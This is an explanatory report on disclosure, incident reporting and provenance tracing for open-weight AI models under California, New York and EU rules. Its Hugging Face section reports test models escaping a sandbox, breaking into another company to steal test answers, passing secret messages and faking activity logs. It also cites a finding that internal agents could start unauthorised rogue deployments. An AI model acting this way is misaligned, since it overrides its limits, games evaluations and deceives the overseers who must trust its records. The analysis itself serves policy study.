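Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might commit sabotage, and redacted parts of the public version. It gave the unredacted report and other materials to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's argument and discusses the redactions before giving METR's own assessment. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. Readers who wonder whether a redacted passage would overturn Anthropic's conclusion can at least consult this review, which METR wrote with access to the full report.

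An attestation covers only the text the attester saw. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of this text, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It promised another if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. In its review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) made the same promise and said it expected the public version to match the planned changes in content, though not necessarily in wording. Without such a commitment, a company could obtain a favourable review and then edit the report.

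With open-weight models, omissions are a bigger problem than redactions. Moonshot never described Kimi K3's training data, so there was no description to redact. A reader who judged openness by counting visible redactions would wrongly rank Moonshot above Anthropic.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The main legal fight over AI trade secrets concerns another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary has to cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them. A developer that removed virology papers for safety would therefore have to disclose,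 at least in outline, that it had filtered the data and why.

The law has no general exemption for open-weight models and no minimum company size. It also applies to people who substantially modify a system for public use, for example by fine-tuning it. As written, it covers many small developers that SB 53 leaves out.

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company objects that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its property by exposing trade secrets, and is too vague. On appeal it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answers that it wants only general descriptions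 and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while xAI's case continues. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law during the case, so it won't settle the constitutional questions.

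xAI has published a summary that names broad groups of data, such as public internet data and material from third parties. OpenAI's summary is similarly general. It is hard to see what a rival could copy from such summaries, which weakens xAI's claim that the law destroys trade secrets. Safety researchers can't learn much from them either.

Legal experts worry that a broad First Amendment ruling in the case could still endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SpaceXAI wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", which would require California to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely tailored to that interest. Bernal applied a less demanding test. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against the company, thinks the courts will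 probably side with California.

A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to the other laws. SB 53 lets developers redact their trade secrets, which weakens the complaint that it takes their property. But being allowed to redact doesn't resolve a company's objection to publishing anything at all.

### Who reads the full text

Outside the EU code, developers mostly choose who reads what they withhold. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. SecureBio tests particular models before release and asks for versions without safeguards, but its staff aren't embedded in the company.

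| Who looks | What they can see | What the developer can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| SecureBio | Versions of a model before release | Identify confidential business information for redaction, but not hide bad results |
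| Outside evaluators under the EU code | The most capable version on the market and the one with the fewest safeguards | Delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |

Under SecureBio's rules, developers see its report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but SecureBio decides what is too hazardous to print. It bases that decision on a standard list of biological requests that models should refuse, or on advice from academics, civil society and governments. A developer therefore can't remove a merely embarrassing finding by claiming it is dangerous. SecureBio also discloses whether the developer paid for the tests, and it refuses funding that depends on the result.

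Anthropic compares the METR staff who work inside it to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access may well be similar, but a bank can't send its examiners away, because they answer to a regulator, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, even if the company never asks for a change.

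There is some evidence that findings unwelcome to developers get published anyway. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without authorisation, but not ones that would be hard to stop.

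Delays matter more when a developer is about to publish weights. The EU code lets a developer withhold an evaluator's warning for 30 business days, which is six weeks. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening the hosted model, and it published K3.1 Pro's after 12. A developer on that schedule could publish its weights about a month before the warning. The code allows a longer delay if publishing the warning would materially increase the risk, and with an open-weight model that could remain true indefinitely.

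Evaluators no longer need an agreement after release, but the EU code still protects them from legal or technical retaliation only if they follow the developer's disclosure procedure, including any permitted delay. A small research group might therefore wait to publish even though nobody could stop it from publishing sooner.

All these arrangements are weakest for the companies that release the most capable open-weight models. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI cannot see Moonshot's training data or Z.AI's failed tests.

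### Protection or cover?

The best argument for redaction is that it lets developers write frankly about weaknesses. If staff knew that attackers and competitors would read every sentence, they would write vaguer reports, and the company might avoid some tests altogether. Under the EU code, a developer can give the regulator raw samples from a dangerous-capability evaluation because it doesn't have to publish them. If it did, the regulator would probably get less detail too.

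Developers also have a commercial argument for redaction, which applies particularly to open weights. A company that gives away its model has little left to keep from competitors except its data and training methods. If publishing the weights also meant revealing how to build the next model, the company might stop publishing them. Researchers would then have a description of how the company made its model, but no weights to study.

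Critics who accept all of this can still object to the developer deciding what to redact. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that supports California in the xAI case, argues that the companies building AI systems shouldn't also control what the public learns about them. Under SB 53, a developer chooses which passages to remove, judges whether its own reasons are good enough, and can keep those reasons vague if stating them would be harmful. It could therefore give the same public-safety reason for hiding a failed test as for hiding a pathogen's name.

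The xAI case gives critics a reason to doubt broad claims of secrecy. xAI had every incentive to show the court that a real trade secret was at risk, but in Bernal's view it offered only general statements about the industry. The developers' reports on biological testing that Ho and Berg examined also left out details that neither attackers nor rivals could have used. But METR read Anthropic's full sabotage report and mostly approved of how it presented the evidence, so some redacted reports are as sound as their developers say.

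Critics of California's redaction clause have the stronger argument, because they mostly object to the lack of review by a regulator. The five grounds for redaction are reasonable, but developers only have to keep the full text for five years and don't have to show it to a regulator. A regulator who had the text could usually tell a hazardous detail from an embarrassing one within an afternoon. For an open-weight model, this review would be most useful before the weights are released.

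## Who must report an incident involving a modified copy?

Model reports and safety frameworks describe what a developer knew when it released a model. Incident reports add what people learn later, when something goes wrong. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give the usual reason for making incident reports compulsory: AI companies know far more than governments about their models' risks and may not volunteer bad news. Reporting quickly can also help the authorities limit the damage or warn other likely victims.

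Lawmakers usually require the developer to report incidents, because it is easy to identify and knows how it trained and tested the model. A developer that hosts its model can also check the logs and repair the fault, but one that has published the weights can't do either for copies that other people run.

### A hospital attack under California's law

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations, three times SB 53's threshold, and publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them. An anonymous group fine-tunes a copy with 10²¹ operations to remove its refusals, then uploads the result. Someone else uses this modified copy to break into a hospital group's computers. The hospitals lose their records for a week, two patients die as a result, and the damage comes to $40 million.

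In SB 53, the California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the hospital attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | Probably not, because the licence allowed the modification |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because the harm is too small |
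| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Probably not, because the attacker was in control |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, because the developer had no controls or monitoring on that copy |

SB 53 doesn't define "unauthorized". If the licence had forbidden removing the safeguards, the group's fine-tuning would arguably have been unauthorised, and the two deaths could make the attack reportable. The same attack might not be reportable under a permissive licence, so a developer that tried to restrict misuse could have more to report than one that didn't.

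"Loss of control" is also undefined. The phrase fits better when a model acts against the wishes of the people running it than when a developer gives up control by publishing the weights. If it covered publication, any injury that someone caused with an open-weight model could be a critical safety incident, which the legislature probably didn't intend.

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The hospital attack would have to do over 25 times as much damage to meet the dollar threshold. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion attack might therefore not qualify if the attacker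 directed the model step by step.

This definition excludes most fraud and deepfakes. Someone who used a modified copy to imitate people's relatives and stole $5,000 from each of 10,000 victims would take $50 million, a twentieth of the threshold. A court might also treat the thefts as 10,000 separate incidents. A fake sexual image can do great harm without physically injuring anyone or damaging property.

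The definition also excludes information that people could get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty to report by showing that a rival's open-weight model would have given the same help, though it might use that argument to claim that a release adds little marginal risk.

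### Whose model is it, and when does the company find out?

If a modified copy gave someone expert help in releasing a pathogen that killed 60 people, that would be a critical safety incident, and a "frontier developer" would have to report it.

The anonymous group is probably not a frontier developer under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, a threshold amount of computing power, and the group used a hundred-thousandth of that amount to modify a model someone else had trained. The modified model itself may well be a frontier model, because the law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. But if modifying such a model made someone a frontier developer, anyone who fine-tuned it on a single machine would have to publish a transparency report.

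That leaves the original company, which SB 53 requires to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The law doesn't specify whether a copy that someone else has modified is still one of "its" models. A cautious company would report the attack anyway, but the wording gives companies a reasonable argument for not doing so.

SB 53 gives the company 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't define discovery. A copy of the file from the police would probably count, but a news story that mentions "an AI model" probably wouldn't. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but SB 53 sets no minimum effort for finding them, so a company that doesn't look may never have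 anything to report.

New York's law uses the same definitions, and Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois also uses the same definition of an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), however, the developer has only 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to wait for proof. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Both states fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine if it doesn't.

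The hospital can also report the attack to California, since the law lets members of the public do so. But the state's Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the reports developers file, so it may ignore the hospital's. The form has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. It doesn't have to identify the derivative or the model it came from.

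Developers file incident reports confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The state doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how often developers file them.

### The same attack in Europe

The two deaths in the hospital attack would make it a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act. Serious harm to health, property or the environment also counts, as do breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so some frauds and deepfakes that California's law doesn't cover could qualify. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models include incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly". A model that followed an attacker's instructions could still have led to the deaths without malfunctioning.

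The company must report serious incidents just as a closed developer would, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover its model. The exemption removes three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to businesses that build on the model, and, for foreign companies, appointing a representative in the EU. It doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The company's model used 30 times that amount.

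Only providers of systemic-risk models have this duty, so an attack using a smaller open-weight model might not trigger it, however many people died.

To qualify for the exemption, a smaller model also needs an open licence. A licence that bans commercial use would not qualify. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but the licence must let anyone modify the model. A developer that forbade users to remove the safeguards would therefore probably lose the exemption.

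The anonymous group would become a provider, with duties of its own, if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

- A third of 3 × 10²⁶ is 10²⁶ operations, or 100,000 times what the group used.
- If the group couldn't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold would drop to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is still some 3,300 times what it used.

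The test protects people who make small, useful changes, such as improving a model's Welsh. But it's a poor guide to the danger of removing safeguards, because removing them takes very little computing power. The European Commission accepts that few current modifications would pass the threshold and calls it "indicative". Its guidelines aren't binding, according to its *General FAQ*, so officials could still argue that the group had significantly increased the risk. They would then have to find the group and show that it had supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity, which may not be true of anonymous people giving a file away.

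The original company probably remains responsible for reporting the attack, though the guidelines don't explicitly settle this. The Commission treats anyone who makes large changes to a model as a provider because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small ones, and removing refusals is perhaps the most foreseeable change.

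Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code have to look for incidents even if they have no logs. They review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and modifiers how to report problems. Their deadlines depend on the harm. Suppose the hospital attack happens on 1 March 2027, and on 10 June the police give the company evidence that its model was involved:

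| Rule | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 25 June, if the attack counts as a critical safety incident |
| New York, 72 hours | 13 June, on the same condition |
| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 2 days | 12 June |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 15 June |
| EU code, death, 10 days | 20 June |

Even the fastest report would arrive more than three months after the attack, because every clock starts with what the developer knows.

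The report might also lack detail. The code eventually requires an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. An open-weight developer would have to leave much of this blank unless the police shared the attacker's files. The developer must also send updates every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, but these can't reach the copies people already have. The Commission would have to decide whether publishing a safer version was enough to close the case.

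### China and other countries

Chinese rules focus more on services and networks than on models. Interim measures from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to deal with illegal content and illegal use, and to report both to the authorities. These measures cover Moonshot's or Z.AI's own hosted service, but apparently not a stranger's copy running on a private machine. Separate measures that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. If the hospitals were in China, they would have to report the attack themselves, perhaps without knowing that the attacker had used AI.

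*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it studied outside the EU had a binding duty in force for providers to report incidents. South Korea's general AI law creates no reporting channel, but the country's financial companies must immediately report AI incidents that could spread through the financial system. That duty falls on businesses that use a model, whoever made or modified it.

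### The Hugging Face intrusion

A developer with full control of its model can also escape these duties. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in an environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

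Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. Commercial hosted models blocked the company's requests for help because the logs contained real attack commands, so it analysed the logs with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

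The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify in California only as deception of the developer. SB 53 excludes such deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

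On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

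OpenAI revealed the incident voluntarily, which let it set the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The change would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach but not the hospital attack, because the developer is no longer training or testing a stranger's copy.

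SB 53's definitions are therefore too narrow for closed models as well as open ones. Publishing the weights also makes it harder to establish which model caused an incident. OpenAI could link the breach to its own test and tell Hugging Face which models were responsible. After an attack with an altered open-weight model, the attacker may be the only person with records showing which model was used.

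### Who should have to report?

The original developer is the obvious candidate. It chose to publish the weights, it usually has money and experts, and it can use what it learns when deciding whether to release its next model. If the police give it the modified copy from the hospital attack, it can test that copy and warn other hospitals. But if the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident, the developer has a reason not to look. New York's "reasonable belief" standard and the EU code's list of sources to check suit open weights better because neither depends on the developer having logs.

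A developer can do more when customers fine-tune its model through its own service. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring original developers to watch for prohibited changes, such as training on data about weapons, and to report them to a regulator or cut off the customer. This kind of rule can't cover someone who has downloaded the weights, because they don't need the developer's service.

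The modifier knows best what changed in the model. A university group that learns of an accident involving its derivative could describe its training data and suggest a cause. But the people most likely to remove safeguards on purpose are the least likely to identify themselves, so a duty to report would mostly burden honest modifiers. If lawmakers want to include small modifiers, deliberate removal of safeguards would be a better criterion for requiring reports than computing power. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, and a rule that covered all accidental weakening would apply to thousands of harmless projects.

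A repository such as Hugging Face knows which account uploaded a derivative, but can't see what people do with it after downloading it. A cloud company that runs the derivative for customers may be able to see the abuse, and it can close an account. Requiring it to look for abuse would mean reading more of its customers' data, including that of hospitals that chose an open-weight model for privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this conflict between monitoring and privacy among its unsolved problems, along with how to divide the work of monitoring when the evidence is scattered among many organisations.

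The deployer (whoever puts the model to use) is often the first to see an accident. If a clinic's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the clinic has a record of the conversation and knows what happened to the patient. In a deliberate attack, though, the deployer is the attacker, so the victim is the best source, as Hugging Face was, even if it can't name the model.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal web-publishing project and supports open weights, would divide obligations according to what each party controls. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, he makes developers responsible for testing and release decisions, distributors for checking a file's origin and integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. This division is sensible for preventing harm but works less well for reporting, where knowledge matters more than control.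 The hospitals had no control over the model that attacked them, but they had the best evidence of what it did.

People also disagree about how much should be reported. The AI Act requires reports only of serious harm, while others want every incident and near miss reported, which would mean more work for companies and regulators. Arnold and Llerena want more kinds of events to require a report, and more detail in each report, than current laws do. If writing a full report would slow the response to an incident, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. This suits open-weight models, because a developer, host or victim could send the first notice with the model's identity marked "suspected" or "unknown". A regulator that received one notice from a hospital and another from a cloud company might connect them before the developer knew anything had happened.

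## Can harm be traced to an open-weight model and its derivatives?

A regulator that receives an incident notice with the model marked "unknown" will want to identify the model later. After the hospital attack, investigators would have to trace the damage to the model that caused it, then to its base model, and finally to the people who removed its refusals.

The middle step is the easiest. If the police seize the attacker's computer and find the modified weights, an ordinary laptop can often match them to a base model within minutes. Without the weights, progress depends on what else investigators have:

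| What investigators have | What they may learn | What can defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| A text | Whether it came from a particular model or a descendant | Too little text, or secret training data |
| A set of images | The family of the image model | Heavy retraining, or images from several models |
| A chance to question the model | Whether it is related to a candidate | Close relatives that behave alike |
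| The weights | The base model, and sometimes the ingredients of a merge | Distillation, added layers or deliberate disguise |

### From an output to a model

The operator of a hosted model can search its logs for the commands used in an attack. When an attacker runs a private copy of a model, only the attacker has its logs. The victim can record the attack, but the record may not identify the model, as Hugging Face found after the July breach.

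A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In text, the software might use a secret key to mark half of all words and then choose the marked ones slightly more often. A 200-word passage without the watermark would contain about 100 marked words, give or take 15. A passage with 140 would almost certainly have come from the watermarked model.

A hosted service can add this pattern to everything the model writes, but people who run the weights themselves can skip that step. Tse and colleagues point out that users can also remove labels built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing the weights. Even a permanent watermark would be of little use in the hospital case, because computer commands are short and leave little choice of wording.

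Investigators can also use an unintended pattern in language models, which tend to remember material from late in their training better than material from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this pattern to test whether a text came from a particular model or one of its descendants. If the text echoes the late material more than the early material, this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

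That test needs either a lot of text or several retrained versions of the model. The tester must also know the order of the training data, which developers may keep secret to avoid copyright claims or protect a commercial advantage. The paper suggests disclosing the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. That would probably tell rivals very little, and it would let outsiders check where a text came from.

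*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes a method that compares sets of eight pictures with stored fingerprints of known image models. On pictures from 29 models that were new to it, the method scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It usually linked lightly modified models to their base, but rarely linked those heavily retrained in a new artistic style. Investigators also need to know which pictures came from the same model. When two of the eight came from a different one, the false-alarm rate of one version rose to about 26%.

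Sometimes investigators can't get a model's weights but can send it prompts, for instance through a chatbot on a criminal website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the suspect model's next-word predictions with those of a possible parent. It also compares them with the predictions of unrelated models, because any two competent models will often agree. If the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 500, the suspect model and the possible parent are probably related. If the figures were 520 and 500, the test would be inconclusive.

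*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that even a clear result doesn't show which of the two models came from the other. The result may not identify the exact parent either. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidates for each of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. The true base was always in the top two but came first only once. In two cases, a chat version of the same base ranked above it. Such a result could help a regulator find the right model family, but it would be a poor reason to hold one release responsible.

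### From a model to its base

The simplest record of a model's lineage is the uploader's own statement. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, lets uploaders name the base model in an optional field, but nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent. Most of these gaps are probably due to carelessness, but someone who has modified a model for crime can also leave the field blank or lie.

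The weights make it harder to lie about a model's origin, because fine-tuning usually changes each number only slightly and the derivative still closely resembles its base. Two models that different teams trained from scratch don't have such similar weights, even if they have the same design.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool that reads numbers from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they match. It needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. On one of its measures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

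The tool's reference collection covers 37 base models. In a trial on 13 models with well-documented parents, it identified the right parent from eight candidates every time, and it made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) used a different method and also separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly. But both trials were small, and neither shows how well the methods work against someone determined to hide a model's origin.

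A court might ask how likely a match is to be a coincidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to calculate this. Researchers can reorder the internal units of a network without changing what the network does. If two models are independent, their real arrangements should match no better than randomly shuffled ones. Suppose researchers shuffle one model 999 times, and the real pair matches better than every shuffled version. If the models were independent, the chance of that result would be only 1 in 1,000. But a strong match could mean either that one model came from the other or that both came from a third.

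Merges are harder because they have several parents. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so for three parents:

y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

Here y is a sample of numbers from the merged model, each x is the matching sample from a parent, and each a is that parent's share. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool finds the shares that fit best. Monarch-7B's maker had published its parents' shares as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, with about −1% for the parents' common base. The tool still did not certify Monarch as a merge, partly because two of the parents were very similar. It also needs a list of possible parents, and if the list includes a grandparent but not the parent, the shares can be misleading.

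Some changes defeat this kind of analysis. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. The student can pick up the teacher's abilities without sharing any of its weights, so comparing their weights reveals no link. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Other researchers have deliberately evaded fingerprints that had seemed robust.

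Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool gives no firm verdict when the estimated probability that one model derives from another is between 50% and 90%. That caution is sensible, because these disputes can be bitter. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

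### Two million models

Working out lineages before an incident would save time. But comparing every pair among two million models would take about two trillion comparisons (2,000,000 × 1,999,999 ÷ 2), or 63 years at 1,000 comparisons a second. Checking each model against 1,000 known base models would take two billion comparisons, or 23 days at the same rate.

Someone would also have to fingerprint the models. At two minutes a model, this would take one machine about seven and a half years, or 100 machines about four weeks, so a large hosting site could do it.

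Checking a model only against known bases requires fewer comparisons, but it finds the model's base and not the steps in between. If one person removed a model's refusals and another then trained the result for hacking, this check would identify the original developer but miss the person who removed the refusals. To find that person's version, investigators would have to compare models within the family. If the two million models fell into 1,000 equal families, this would take about two billion more comparisons. Real families vary in size, and one with 200,000 members would need 20 billion by itself.

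Even a complete map of the models on a public site would leave out every copy that people modify and keep private, and the attacker's copy may well be one of them.

### From a model to a person

The weights don't record who changed them. Two strangers who run the same public tool on the same base model may end up with almost identical files. Investigators therefore depend on ordinary evidence, such as an upload account, a payment or a seized computer. Even if they find the person who removed the model's refusals, that person may never have met the attacker.

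Developers can hide a mark in the weights before release, for example by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. If the mark survives later changes, it can help identify the base model. Once the weights are public, though, everyone downloads the same file, so the mark can't show who made a derivative. During a staged release, a developer could give each vetted tester a differently marked copy and find out who leaked one. None of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues surveyed reported using such a mark.

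### How use restrictions disappear

Licences could also help trace a derivative back to the original model. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which would tell the recipient where the model came from.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how far such restrictions pass from a model to its derivatives. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between models and their parents. Among the models at the top of a family tree, 1,916 had licences that restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. These models had 133,812 descendants within ten steps.

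A program classified the licences, and Xu and colleagues checked it against 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% contained restrictions, and it identified 91% of the licences with restrictions.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction roughly halved every 1.31 steps. On a curve that starts at 100%, the share left after h steps is:

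0.5^(h ÷ 1.31)

That gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. Fine-tuning copies a model's abilities automatically, but a restriction stays visible only if each new uploader repeats it.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record was good enough to work out which terms applied to a model. One step from the source, it was sufficient for only 38% of models. That share sometimes rose above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share drops below a fifth there. The name understates the problem at earlier steps, since the record is already insufficient for most models one step from the source.

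Merging seems to weaken restrictions a little further. When a merged model had both restrictive and permissive parents, its maker gave it a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restrictive. The merged models' ages might explain part of that difference.

Licence terms persist better in ordinary software than on Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues examined PyPI, a large collection of Python packages that list their dependencies in a form computers can read. They scored licences from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the strictest. Starting from packages with a score of 1, the average fell to 0.42 after two dependency steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. This suggests that openness alone doesn't make terms disappear. The comparison is loose, because the PyPI score measures how strict licences are, while the Hugging Face figures measure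 whether a restriction is visible.

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if a hosting site filled in missing licences. Copying terms from a model's ancestors didn't move the horizon until the site reached more than half of the models with gaps, because many of them have no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every targeted model to declare a licence moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%. Part of that gain is artificial, because the simulation treats a model with no known ancestry as restricted, which settles its status without revealing where it came from.

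Other studies also find that restrictions get lost. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed models into the software projects that use them and found that only 0.4% of machine-learning licences with use restrictions survived. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cases where a model's licence banned commercial use but its derivative's licence allowed almost anything.

Many popular models have no use restrictions to begin with. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which set no limits on use.

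Xu and colleagues studied only one site at one point in time, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from the public record. Their most useful finding for tracing harm is that the public record is unreliable even among people who mostly have nothing to hide.

### How known harms came to light

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the downstream effects of open-weight models among the things that are hard to monitor. The March 2026 report, written for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government and outside experts. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The report collects such views and doesn't estimate how much harm goes unnoticed, but known cases show why participants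 were worried.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt searched public listings and found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each made to imitate a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The researchers could count the variants because the makers had advertised them, often with the name of the person depicted. But the download figures don't show how many fake images people made or what they did with them.

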